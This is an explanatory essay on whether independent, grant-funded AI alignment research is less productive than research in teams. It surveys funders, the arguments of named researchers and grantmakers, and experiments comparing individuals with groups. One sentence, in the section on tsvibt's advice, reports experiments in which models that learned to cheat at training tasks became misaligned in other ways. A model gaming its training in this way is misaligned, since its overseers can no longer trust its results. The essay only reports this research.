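# Is Independent, Grant-Funded Alignment Research Less Productive Than Research in Teams?

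## Who independent alignment researchers are, and what the comparison measures

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, universities or non-profits. Others work independently and live on personal grants, often for a few months at a time, with no employer and sometimes no colleagues. People in the field disagree about whether independent researchers produce less.

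Alignment research is broad. *Our priority research areas*, the agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, runs roughly from the most theoretical questions to the most empirical. The grant winners in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* include economists at Yale and MIT who are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and LawZero, a non-profit that is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A theorist may need little more than time and a good critic. Someone who runs experiments on large models also needs the models and computing power, so the same small grant goes much further for a theorist.

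### Working arrangements

The smallest unit is one person with a grant lasting between three months and a year. That person picks the research question, and nobody is obliged to read the drafts. Sometimes two people share a project as equals. A small non-profit adds a payroll, a few colleagues and usually a shared agenda (a set of research questions the group has agreed to pursue). University groups have a professor in charge and students who stay for years. Teams inside AI companies have what a non-profit has, plus the company's own models and computers.

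*Some advice on independent research*, written by a doctoral student, compares academia, industry and independent work as the three default options for a newcomer. It identifies the big difference as mentorship, meaning regular guidance from a more experienced researcher on what to work on and how. Doctoral students and junior staff mostly get this guidance without asking, while people on grants have to seek it out.

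Fellowships fall between independent research and research in teams. They last some months and pair newcomers with mentors; MATS is one. OpenAI has started another, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support, mentors from OpenAI's staff and an optional desk in Berkeley alongside the other fellows. OpenAI expects each of them to finish a paper, a dataset or something similar. Fellows come from outside the company and cannot use its internal systems, but the company pays and advises them, so whether they count as independent depends on how the word is defined.

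### Three meanings of "independent"

"Independent" can mean self-employed. BlueDot, a British organisation that runs AI safety courses and makes grants, specifies in the terms of its *Career Transition Grants* that the people it funds are not its employees, workers or contractors.

It can also mean working alone, which is a fact about someone's week and not about their contract.

"Independent" can also mean outside the companies that build the most capable models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* uses the word this way. It announced $7.5 million in February 2026 for the Alignment Project, the UK AISI fund that also pays the Yale and MIT economists, who are salaried professors with colleagues at their universities. The £27 million fund was for "independent alignment research", but it was nearly closed to self-employed researchers. For the 2025 round, UK AISI's *The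 Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited eligibility to academic institutions, non-profits and companies, and asked for the organisation's legal registration number. It also listed "independent researcher" as a possible organisational status, so someone with a host institution or their own company might have been eligible. UK AISI also pays monthly in arrears, which is difficult for anyone living on the money.

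EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists grants to people who were independent in some senses but not others. Connor Flexman received $20,000 for independent research "in collaboration with John Salvatier", so he was self-employed but did not work alone. Tegan McCaslin had just left a research organisation and planned to do her own projects while she looked for senior people to work under, so her independence was partly a gap between jobs. Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science who lived on a teaching assistantship, wanted $30,000 to free up time for alignment. He had recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team. A doctoral student whose department does no alignment work has a supervisor and an office full of colleagues, but perhaps none of them can help with alignment research.

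John Wentworth worked on his own research agenda outside any institution, and also supervised many of the scholars in one round of MATS. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021) lists a $50,000 grant for his alignment research, which the fund's managers recommended to a private donor.

The dispute about productivity is mainly about people like Wentworth and Flexman, who do research on a personal grant with no employer to set the agenda. "Independent researcher" here means such a person, with or without collaborators. It does not include members of a well-staffed team that is independent only in the sense of being outside the AI companies.

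### How funders came to pay individuals

For several years the main source of such grants was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which started in 2017. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its first two rounds of grants went mostly to established organisations. Sempere recounts in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* that new managers then took over and, from November 2018, made more grants and riskier ones.

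In its April 2019 round, the LTFF paid out $875,150 to 21 recipients. Three organisations received $250,000 in total, and the other 18 grants, of between $10,000 and $70,000 each, went to named people. Going by the grant descriptions, only four of those 18 paid a single person to do technical alignment research, at $30,000 each. The rest funded such things as a biosecurity summit, forecasting software, YouTube videos and a community centre in Moscow. The LTFF's totals are therefore a poor measure of the number of independent alignment researchers, though better data is often unavailable.

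The totals did grow quickly. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund's departing chair counted 211 applications and 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020, and 878 applications and 263 grants worth about $9.1 million from March 2022 to March 2023. The average grant changed little (roughly $38,000 in 2020 and $35,000 later), so nearly all of the growth was in the number of grants. The share of applications funded rose from about 16% to 30%. The chair had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, and thought this brought in good projects that no other funder would have seen.

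A former fund manager who replied to the post was less happy with the results. The manager said that fund managers had only a few hours a week for the fund, and that new organisations with large budgets take a long time to assess, so they favoured individuals, especially those they or their friends already knew. If that is right, LTFF grantees were not a random sample of the people who might do alignment research alone, and any comparison with people in teams is between groups that already differed before the grants were made.

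Individuals could also apply to other funders, including Lightspeed Grants, which was funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund went back to fixed rounds as a trial.

### Who pays individuals in 2026

The LTFF closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Caleb Parikh, who had led it, explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He and the other managers had work they thought mattered more, and other grantmakers now ran large programmes of their own. Some of the grants that excited him most, including those to individuals, were also legally complicated and risky for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. None of these reasons concerns how much the grantees produced, so the closure is not evidence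 against funding individuals. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor.

That successor is the Transformative AI Fund. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, individuals may apply at any time, and it has full-time staff, unlike the LTFF. It also has a different emphasis. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin (2026) argues that the field has plenty of ways to find and train people but lacks organisations able to hire them. A researcher who wants to work alone on a problem for a year is eligible, but is probably not the kind of applicant Lundin most wants.

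Much of the LTFF's leftover money goes through a new platform. Funders on it choose whose recommendations to follow and split the cost of projects that several of them like. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected a first round of $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations by about 23 October 2026 and further rounds every three months. Individuals can apply, and if their work counts as charitable, the platform finds a charity to take legal responsibility for the grant.

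BlueDot is now far bigger by number of grants than the LTFF ever was. BlueDot's *Grants* reports $4.3 million across 1,359 Rapid Grants, which go up to $20,000 and average a little over $3,000. The first 77, described in BlueDot's *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*, were mostly a few hundred dollars for computing. Rapid Grants are too small to live on for long, but Career Transition Grants can replace a salary. They range from $20,000 to $200,000, with $5.3 million given to 84 people so far, an average of about $63,000. (Both programmes also cover biosecurity.) BlueDot supervises Career Transition grantees a good deal more than the word "independent" suggests, as it expects full-time work, weekly updates and regular check-ins at which the grantee and a BlueDot contact decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan.

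Coefficient Giving, the large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, mainly gives upskilling grants, which pay people to learn the field rather than produce new results. Its *Career development and transition funding* covers graduate degrees, unpaid internships and self-study; one of its examples is a physics PhD who spends six months on a machine-learning curriculum and practice projects. Manifund gives budgets to individuals who each make grants on their own judgement. Its *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million, some of them to organisations. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, computing and office space in San Francisco or Berlin, and favours applicants who will attend in person. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that the programme has stopped taking applications and that a similar one in 2026 is unlikely.

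So a person without an employer has more places to apply for funding than in 2019. But many of the funders pay for a career move, a new organisation or a few weeks of computing time, and only some of the money supports a year of research by one person.

### What "productive" could mean

Upskilling grants are the first difficulty, because it makes little sense to hold a lack of papers against someone whose grant was for working through textbooks. Such a grant may even end early because it succeeded, since a BlueDot grantee who finds a full-time job returns the unspent money. The grantee's later research is then credited to the employer, and the grant appears to have produced nothing.

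For grants that do aim at results, productivity can be measured as output per person, per dollar, or per hour of a mentor's time. Most people seem to have output per person in mind. Output per dollar is more favorable to cheaper arrangements like independent grants, since a grantee has no office manager and usually earns less. Output per mentor hour matters if good mentors are scarcer than money.

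The comparison also depends on whether it measures the average result or the best one. Lundin expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing, and an occasional large success to make up for them. Funding projects on this expectation is called hits-based giving. A funder who does this cares about the total, and therefore about the mean, which a single great success can raise a lot. A person deciding whether to leave a job for a grant should probably care more about the median, because it is closer to what will happen to them. The claims that independent research "usually goes badly" and that it "produces the best work" may therefore both be true.

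The last choice is whether to count papers or judge their value. Counting misses work that is unpublished or hard to find. When Sempere searched for the output of early LTFF grantees, many had left almost no trace online, but further enquiry showed that some of them had done such work. Judging value is difficult because informed people disagree about what the same work is worth. Oliver Habryka, who recommended Turner's grant in 2019, thought Turner's line of research very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. He backed it because he admired how Turner worked and because other researchers he trusted were excited about the results.

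An invented example shows how much the comparison depends on these choices. Suppose ten people each work for a year on a $60,000 grant, and ten others work for a year in a team that costs $200,000 per person. The grantees get 50 hours of mentoring in total, and the team gets 800. A panel scores everyone's work. Eight of the grantees score 1 point, one scores 2 and one scores 40. In the team, eight people score 7 and two score 12.

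| Measure | Ten on grants | Ten in a team | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 8 | 20 | Team |
| Mean score per person | 5 | 8 | Team |
| Median score | 1 | 7 | Team |
| Best single score | 40 | 12 | Grants |
| Points per $100,000 | 8.3 | 4 | Grants |
| Points per mentor hour | 1 | 0.1 | Grants |

The bottom row makes the grantees look better than it should, since anyone who never meets a mentor would score infinitely high on it. A fairer measure would be how much an extra hour of mentoring adds to the same person's work, but that can't be calculated from the table. With only ten people in each group, the grantees' lead in points per dollar also depends on the one grantee who scored 40. If that grantee were replaced by one who scored 1, the grants would yield 1.8 points per $100,000, less than half of what the team does.

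## The arguments for working alone and for working in an organisation

Most of the arguments about independent alignment research come from people who were giving career advice or deciding on grants, and who rarely say which measure of productivity they mean. Some of these arguments conflict less than they seem to, because people who advise newcomers tend to think about a typical newcomer, while people who want the field to have better ideas tend to think about the few researchers who might have them.

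### Finding the right questions

John Wentworth set out a case for independence in a 2021 guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He starts from the state of the field. Researchers in a mature science share concepts, methods and standard problems, which the historian Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm. Wentworth thinks alignment has no paradigm: nobody has the answers, and nobody yet knows the right way to frame the questions. He compares it with optics before Newton, when, according to Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. His argument goes roughly like this:

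1. A central part of alignment research is finding the right concepts and questions.
2. That takes people who are not committed to the strategies of existing senior researchers and organisations.
3. Independent researchers have no such commitment.
4. So alignment suits independent research especially well.

He also advises independents to use knowledge that few others in the field have. He has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. If progress depends on such an unlikely combination, a hundred people with different backgrounds and no common plan probably have a better chance of finding it than a hundred people who divide up one agenda.

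Wentworth limits his conclusion to people who already have a broad technical education, probably at graduate level, and who like working out for themselves what to do. He expects the lack of a ready-made agenda to be a big advantage for them, but does not claim that most people would do better alone. He also acknowledges that independents have to explain at length why their problem matters and why their tools might work, because they can't rely on shared assumptions. Experienced researchers ignore most posts that look unpromising to them, so some of these explanations go unread.

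Richard Ngo is more sceptical about newcomers who look for new concepts. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), he tells junior researchers to assume that "conceptual research" is useless until someone turns it into code or theorems, and that they will have to do this themselves. He makes an exception for threat modelling, working out how advanced AI might lead to a catastrophe. He says senior researchers with a lot of hands-on experience may be able to think mainly about high-level solutions, but newcomers can't plan on that.

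Ngo also lists Wentworth's work on natural abstractions among the directions that newcomers overrate. The idea is that very different minds would arrive at many of the same high-level concepts, such as "tree", because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. Ngo and Wentworth could agree that the field needs new concepts and still disagree about whether Wentworth has found any. So a panel of judges who think like Wentworth would score independent theorists much higher than a panel who think like Ngo would, even if both read the same work.

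The weakest step in Wentworth's argument is probably the claim that new questions require people with no commitment to existing strategies. The claim is plausible because employers usually hire for a particular project. But a few people with a strange idea can start an organisation and hire others to work on that idea full-time. An independent researcher can also adopt somebody else's framework, and may have to if they don't come up with an original idea before the money runs out.

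One reader of Wentworth's guide drew almost the opposite lesson from the lack of a paradigm. The reader thought people should work on concrete technical problems until alignment becomes an ordinary academic subject with agreed ways of measuring progress, and warned that good research takes longer without a supervisor. On this view, the absence of shared standards is a reason to have colleagues, because someone working alone may go wrong for a long time before finding out.

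### Deference and problems that are hard to explain

The alignment researcher tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, also advises people to find their own questions. By then, tsvibt had worked for about ten years on what tsvibt considers the core of the problem (how to design a very capable AI that does what people would want) and had done some mentoring, with unknown success.

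The argument begins with deference, which means accepting other people's answers without checking them. Everyone has to do this, because nobody can check everything. But some of those answers also determine what people study. A newcomer who takes it on trust that today's language models are a good guide to future AI may spend years experimenting on them, and by the time doubts arise, a whole career rests on that assumption. According to tsvibt, this kind of deference will probably stop people from contributing much to the important problems unless they question what they took on trust.

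According to tsvibt, the most important problems are "illegible", meaning that it is hard to explain them to others or to show progress on them. Funders, employers, mentors and collaborators prefer problems they can understand, so people who work on illegible ones should expect less support from all of them.

If tsvibt is right, a simple comparison of results is unfair to some independent researchers. People whose questions are hardest to explain would tend to end up working alone, and their questions would produce few visible results in any setting. The difference in results would then be a selection effect, caused by who ends up in each group rather than by what the group does to them. But the same reasoning would also excuse someone who has spent three years alone on a bad idea, and the two cases look much the same from the outside.

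Neither argument is strictly about having an employer. A researcher on a grant can defer to a famous blogger as easily as an employee can defer to a manager. tsvibt doesn't object to mentors, but thinks their advice should be firm and abstract. tsvibt compares this to a good climbing coach, who might tell a climber to try a wider range of attempts but let the climber work out where to put each foot.

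Illegible problems are also harder to work on for anyone who lives on grants. Wentworth tells applicants to write up their strategy with plenty of examples, and to be able to say clearly what the most important problems in the field are and how they plan to solve them. A person on a six-month grant may have to persuade a funder twice a year, while an employee with a trusting manager may have to make their case much less often. Research on the problems that are hardest to explain might therefore go best inside organisations willing to wait for results, if enough of them existed.

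Some readers of tsvibt's advice asked what proper alignment research would look like. One pointed to recent experiments in which models that learned to cheat at their training tasks also became misaligned in other ways, unless the training presented the cheating as acceptable. In reply, tsvibt said that it barely makes sense to call such work alignment research, though it can be good research and helps other people see the risks. In tsvibt's analogy, the field is like ancient Greeks who want to reach the moon. Most current work is like drawing better sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and most theoretical work on the nature of agents is like mathematicians playing around, which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time.

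tsvibt believes something else would work better but doesn't know what, and described this belief as basically a guess about method. That leaves very little to measure. Someone who holds this view could reasonably say that even a long list of strong papers from a company team has no bearing on the question.

### What organisations do to people's research

Many people in alignment believe that most researchers do worse work alone than in a university, a non-profit or a company. In an online discussion about whether donors should fund people or organisations, one participant gave this as an objection to funding people. Another disagreed for the following reasons.

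This participant thought that jobs at AI companies had led many former alignment researchers into work that mostly makes AI systems more capable. Many academics had made the same move, or had started chasing prestige in ways that destroyed most of the value of their research. In the participant's opinion, most of the best work came from independents and very small organisations, including Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which the participant described as teams of three or four. Many independents fail to get anywhere, and organisations get more reliable output from the people they hire. But much of that output seemed to the participant to do more harm than good, because people who get stuck on a hard research problem drift into engineering work that their employer can use.

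The argument's premises are therefore that organisations reward work they can publish or sell, and that people who are stuck move towards whatever is rewarded. If both are true, organisations may well produce more papers per person while contributing less to alignment. In the invented example of ten grantees and ten team members, the count would be meaningful only after someone had sorted the team's 20 papers into helpful and harmful ones.

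There is some evidence for the first premise. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what staff could publish from around 2022, as they began to turn research into products. A former OpenAI employee recalled that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than the quality of the work, and the employee thought that this affected which projects people were willing to start. This is one anonymous account of one company, though a believable one. It also doesn't apply to non-profits and universities, which have their own incentives but usually no product to protect.

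People who think better of the companies' safety teams reply that much depends on the team. Some teams are good at finding useful work that the company won't resist. Commercial and safety interests also sometimes coincide; for example, no company wants its model to help a bioterrorist. And companies decide which alignment methods go into their models, so a good idea from outside may never get used. The participant who defended independents knew of a promising researcher who had joined a company and was now writing to convince colleagues there about which research matters. The participant thought this better than work on capabilities but worse than the research it had replaced. Someone who cares more about what companies do with their models might prefer it to that research.

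The claim about the best work is also a better argument for small teams than for working alone. Someone in a group of three has colleagues who read drafts and notice mistakes, and probably shares an agenda with them. If groups of three or four do best, the right advice for many independents would be to find two or three collaborators.

The wider discussion had the same ambiguity. Supporters of funding people argued that a company with a bad product loses customers, whereas a non-profit with a vague goal can waste money for years without anyone noticing. That worry is fair, but a single researcher with a vague goal has no customers either. One sceptic asked why an individual would avoid this problem better than a small team, and whether the real proposal was to fund people in informal collaborations. The best answer was that funders should choose a person and let them decide on projects and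 partners. This is an argument about who should control the money, and it would apply equally to a researcher with four collaborators or none.

### Grantmakers and grantees in 2020

In December 2020, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund spent four days answering questions online. One questioner had noticed that the fund rarely gave individuals a second or third grant, and worried that grantees would go back to safer work in academia or at established organisations.

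Adam Gleave, one of the managers, replied that the fund was happy to renew grants to people who were making strong progress and for whom independent work was still the best option. It had just renewed its support for Robert Miles and Joe Collman, whom it had first funded in 2019. But most grants to individuals paid for a change of career or a single project, so he didn't expect most to continue. The standard for a renewal was also higher than for a first grant. The fund practised hits-based giving, but saw no reason to pay again for a project that had clearly failed.

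Gleave thought such grants were useful because employers avoid risk. Firing people is bad for morale, and internships take up a lot of supervisors' time, so an employer may turn down a candidate who could be either excellent or useless. A grant lets that person build a record that an employer can look at. This argument supports independent work as a trial period, even if people produce less during it than they would in a job.

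He was less enthusiastic about independence as a long-term arrangement. He tended to think it was hard to do great work alone, and before funding someone he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit them. He added that some managers worried more than he did about perverse incentives in established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent research.

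Linda Linsefors objected that the organisations had too few openings. Every entry-level job in AI safety was very competitive, she said, so a rejection was weak evidence of whether the applicant would have done well in the job. Asya Bergal, another manager, agreed, and gave this as one reason she was excited about funding independent work.

Gleave also largely agreed. He often saw extremely talented people fail to get into AI doctoral programmes that he was sure would have accepted them a few years earlier. He was glad to temporarily fund people who were likely to get a job within a few years, but he was hesitant about a large share of the field working independently for good. He thought that organisations offered huge advantages in structure and mentorship, and if they were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster. A flourishing community of independent researchers might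 change his mind. The online forums where alignment researchers share and discuss their work were a start, but independence still seemed to him much worse than a job, especially for anyone who might want a conventional career later.

Linsefors answered that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations were already a proof of concept, since they had no mentors in AI safety and less support than independents had in 2020. She said an organisation is in a way a solidified collaboration between independent researchers. She accepted that it might be good for the field's reputation if most researchers worked in universities or at respected places like DeepMind, but she wanted a minority to stay free of the pressures there. She also expected the field to outgrow its organisations. If jobs became too scarce, she said, people would optimise for getting hired. She was trying out looser structures,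 built on personal connections, that could grow more easily.

Linsefors's point about the founders shows that people can succeed in AI safety without a mentor, but not how often they do. If ten people founded organisations and 300 others tried alignment research alone and gave up, the founders' stories would sound the same. We also can't compare the founders with mentored researchers from that period, because there was hardly anyone in the field to act as a mentor. And some of the founders may have learned how to do research from supervisors in other subjects. Estimating the odds would require a list of everyone who started at about the same time, including those who left.

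Much of the disagreement between Gleave and Linsefors comes from comparing grants with different alternatives. Gleave compared a grant with a job at a good organisation, while Linsefors compared it with having no job in the field, which was the situation many applicants faced. A person could do worse research on a grant than in a team and still do far more for alignment than they would in a job outside the field. Both could therefore be right, and a funder who agreed with both would fund individuals while trying to create more jobs in the field.

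Oliver Habryka, also a manager, answered the original question by describing the fund's limits. He didn't think the LTFF could check on organisations well enough to justify giving one of them $1 million a year, or even $500,000. He also said three organisations at $500,000 each would take up almost all of the fund's budget. He was content for the LTFF to act more like a venture fund, which pays for the early stages and leaves the rest to others. So the fund's many small grants to individuals partly reflected its limited time and money, and they don't imply that its managers thought individuals did better work.

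Another commenter, gavintaylor, mentioned virtual research institutes, which let independent researchers apply to academic funders and handle the money for them. When Linsefors asked why an intermediary was needed, Steven Byrnes replied that government funders want to deal with an institution that has handled their paperwork before, and that a charity can pay another charity more easily than it can pay an individual. Such an institute may also formally employ people who need health insurance or welfare benefits. But it doesn't provide a research agenda or a supervisor, so it lacks the supervision and structure that Gleave's argument was about.

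### Is mentorship the constraint?

Ngo's view of newcomers rests on a broader claim that alignment is "mentorship-constrained". In *AGI safety career advice*, he argues that the main priority for people with little research experience should be finding the best mentor they can, for example in a professor's laboratory or through an internship at an AI company. He allows that people occasionally start doing great work without mentorship, but advises anyone who wants to try to choose research with fast feedback, so that the experiments reveal some of the mistakes a mentor would have caught.

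Ngo's argument is roughly that research is a skill newcomers lack and would learn much faster from someone who already has it, so most of them will do better with a mentor. This supports working in an organisation only to the extent that mentors are easier to find there. A person on a grant may have a weekly call with an excellent mentor, while a junior employee may have a manager with no time.

If mentors are scarce, the argument is also weaker as advice to individuals, because many newcomers won't get one whatever they do. They can either work without a mentor or not do alignment research yet. Ngo suggests looking for a mentor outside the field, because most of the best researchers and mentors don't work on alignment, but only if the mentor is keen to supervise something relevant to alignment. A doctorate takes years, and he thought powerful AI might arrive soon.

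Other people doubt that outside mentors would help much. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that universities have a much better supply of senior researchers, while safety groups linked to effective altruism seemed short of people who could mentor juniors. A critic replied that these researchers won't necessarily have anything useful to say about safety. The critic's impression was that most people doing safety research in universities have supervisors who don't have very smart thoughts about long-term alignment.

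Ngo and tsvibt may be talking about different things that a mentor teaches. A good machine-learning professor can show a student how to find a bug, design an experiment and read an ambiguous result, and none of this requires an opinion about alignment. Judging which alignment problem is worth three years of work takes research taste, and the professor may have no more of that than the student. An outside mentor would then be more useful to experimenters like the ones Ngo has in mind than to people who want to work on the questions tsvibt cares about.

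Ngo also describes a friend who found work despite the shortage of jobs that Linsefors complains about. She had worked at four of the top alignment organisations, and each created her job only after she wrote to suggest that it hire someone with her skills. Organisations evidently fill some jobs that they never advertise. But his friend may be very unusual, and the approach would stop working if every rejected applicant tried it.

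### Hobbhahn's paradox and the typical grant

In *Some advice on independent research*, Marius Hobbhahn combines the arguments about skill and about jobs into what he calls a "perceived paradox". He writes that to do good independent research, a person has to set an agenda, have basic research skills and self-discipline, and find some way of checking and correcting the work. Organisations often want to hire people who can do all this, which gives them better options than working alone. People who can't do it yet will probably produce weak research alone, unless they have a mentor or are especially talented. So there seem to be very few people who should work independently.

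Hobbhahn doesn't accept this conclusion, and gives five kinds of exception:

- Master's and doctoral students can do alignment research on the side or between jobs, since they have already learned some of the skills elsewhere. He considers this the most obvious case for a project of less than a year.
- Some people have an agenda that no existing group is pursuing. His main example is Wentworth.
- Some don't want a full-time job, perhaps because of family or other commitments.
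- Some are good enough for a job, but there aren't enough jobs.
- Some want to stay independent for other reasons, such as flexibility or where they live. One reader had worked independently because hardly any organisation would hire a remote worker, and the reader didn't want to move.

The most important exception for Wentworth's argument is the researcher with an unusual agenda. An organisation may want to hire this researcher but have no interest in their question. Taking the job would then mean giving up the question, so the better option that the paradox assumes isn't really available. Hobbhahn thinks even this researcher should eventually start mentoring others, which would gradually build a team, because an agenda good enough to fund is probably worth more than one person's time.

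Some very capable researchers work alone because they want part-time work or refuse to move. If there are many of them, it would be a mistake to assume that independent researchers are simply the people organisations turned down.

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes a similar circle from the applicant's side. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical alignment work, wants the most competent people it can find and turns away the others. Those people could try to become good enough through independent research, but anyone who is good enough to get a grant has already spent a lot of time studying. So Hobbhahn's paradox applies to grants as well as jobs, though less strongly as long as funders accept riskier candidates than employers do.

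Hobbhahn also guesses how a typical grant goes. Someone excited about alignment has an idea and writes a proposal. A funder with general knowledge of the field finds it plausible and funds it. The first weeks go fairly well, but then the researcher meets unexpected obstacles. These turn out to be worse than they looked, so the researcher cuts the project down to get around them. The smaller project is still too ambitious, so the researcher picks one small question from the original plan. The researcher makes some progress on it, but the grant is nearly over, so the researcher publishes an unfinished write-up. A few people say kind things about it, but the researcher is dissatisfied and moves on to something else.

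The story is believable partly because nobody in it does anything stupid. A supervisor might have said in the second week that the plan was too big, or in the second month that it was time to drop it, and Hobbhahn notes that independent researchers have to make such decisions themselves. But the story is his guess, not based on a count of grants. Projects in universities and companies also shrink and end in unfinished write-ups, so the story is evidence against independence only if this happens more often, or does more harm, when people work alone.

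Hobbhahn advises independent researchers to describe the project in two or three pages before starting, send the description to someone more senior, look for collaborators, join a programme such as MATS, and promise from the outset to publish something even if nothing works. Following all of this advice gives them much of what Gleave thought independents lacked. An organisation would normally supply these things, but independents have to arrange them themselves, and Hobbhahn thinks many don't, either because it feels scary or because they don't know they can.

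Hobbhahn concludes that independent research has so little structure that some people excel at it and others get almost nothing out of it. This would explain why people who have seen different examples disagree so much about it. He worries that independent research could become the standard answer whenever organisations are full, and that talented people who have a bad year on a grant may then give up on the field.

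### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the dispute is about values or about what counts as alignment research. No count of papers or prizes will tell Ngo and Wentworth whether natural abstractions matter. But both sides also rely on factual claims that evidence could support or undermine:

- **The same person usually does less valuable research alone than in an organisation.** Gleave thinks something like this, at least for great work. A test would follow people who move between the two, or compare applicants who only just got a place in an organisation with those who only just missed one.
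- **Independents and groups of three or four produce most of the best work.** This needs a list of the best work from judges who don't know where it came from. It also needs a count of how many people work in each arrangement, because a group that does half of the research should produce about half of the best research by luck alone.
- **Results vary more among independents than among people in teams.** If Hobbhahn is right, independents should be over-represented among both the failures and the great successes.
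- **A mentor makes people better researchers, even a mentor from another field.** Ngo's advice depends on this. The difficulty is that good mentors choose promising students, so the best evidence would come from cases where chance or some outside event decided who had a mentor.
- **Organisations change what people work on.** A researcher could compare the topics that people studied before and after they joined a company or a university department with the topics of similar people who stayed outside.
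- **New questions tend to come from people with no commitment to an existing agenda.** Wentworth relies on this. It would be possible to trace where the field's current research agendas began, and to check in other sciences whether individuals or groups open up more new directions.
- **Many of the people whom organisations reject would have done well there.** Linsefors and Bergal thought so in 2020. Later records of applicants who narrowly missed a job or a fellowship would help to show whether they were right.
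- **Regular contact with other researchers can replace most of what an organisation provides.** Gleave doubted this in 2020 and said that he would love to be wrong. The relevant comparison is between independents who have collaborators or a shared office and independents who work entirely alone.

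## Individuals against groups in controlled experiments

Experimenters can randomly assign people to work alone or in a group, so the two sets of people are alike at the start. This removes the selection effect that makes alignment grantees hard to compare with people in teams. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals* reports that researchers have compared individuals with groups for more than 80 years and have often reached conflicting conclusions. Much of the conflict comes from the tasks they chose.

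### Steiner's three kinds of task

In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks by how group members' efforts combine. In an additive task, the contributions add up, as when several people pull on a rope. In a disjunctive task, the group succeeds if any one member does, as with a riddle. In a conjunctive task, the weakest member limits the whole group, as when climbers roped together move at the pace of the slowest.

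Steiner also proposed a formula, which Loughborough College's *Theories of team effectiveness* gives as:

actual productivity = potential productivity − losses due to faulty processes

A group's potential productivity is the best its members could achieve at a task. Groups lose productivity when members wait for each other, argue, or leave the work to someone else. According to *Task performance*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes, a group should do as well as its best member on a disjunctive task, but it needs to recognise who that is. A group of three may include one person with the right answer and still settle on a wrong one.

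Research has parts of all three kinds. Running a long series of similar experiments is mostly additive, and finding a new concept is closer to disjunctive. A finished paper is partly conjunctive, because a good idea is worth little if the experiment has a serious bug. Conjunctive tasks are a problem for individuals as well as teams. A team can give each part of a project to whoever does it best, but someone who works alone has to do every part, including the part they are worst at.

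### Twelve people or four teams

Making important discoveries is mostly a disjunctive task, since the field benefits if anyone succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that twelve people work separately for a year and each has a 3% chance of an important result. The chance that all twelve fail is 0.97 to the power of 12, or 69.4%, so the chance of at least one success is 30.6%. If the same people worked in four teams of three, each team would need an 8.7% chance, about 2.9 times one person's, to do equally well.

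A team would reach 8.7% even if its members only carried on with their own projects, because that is the chance that at least one of three people working independently succeeds. It would fall short if its members dropped two of their three ideas to work on the third, unless the extra help nearly tripled that idea's chance of success.

The calculation assumes that all twelve people have different ideas, but people with no shared agenda may duplicate each other's work without knowing it. If the twelve cover only six distinct ideas, and a second attempt at the same idea adds nothing, the chance of at least one success falls to 16.7%. To match that, four teams with four different ideas each need only a 4.5% chance of success, about one and a half times one person's chance.

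Teams can duplicate each other too. If Wentworth is right about how varied independents' ideas are, the first version of the calculation is closer to the truth for the people he has in mind. The second may be closer for newcomers who have all taken the same introductory course.

### Why brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas

In a "nominal group", people work separately and researchers pool their results afterwards. A nominal group is the fair comparison for a team of the same size, because four people should produce more than one person even if they never speak to each other.

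Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in a 1957 book, claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. His rules were to aim for many ideas, welcome wild ones, build on other people's and criticise nothing. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block asked people to brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They then pooled the ideas of people who had worked alone to form "nominal groups" of four, which had nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

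Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for this in Tübingen. Group members might free ride, leaving the effort to others. They might keep ideas to themselves for fear of what people will think. Or they might lose ideas because only one person can talk at a time, which is called production blocking.

In the first experiment, 48 schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. Some expected the researchers to assess each person's output, and others expected them to assess only the pooled output of four people. The boys who expected personal assessment suggested more ideas, so free riding probably reduced the others' output. But the real groups averaged 28 ideas and the nominal groups about 75, and the gap was large under both sets of instructions. The average quality of the ideas was similar, so the nominal groups also produced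 more good ones (between 6 and 13 per group, against 2 or 3).

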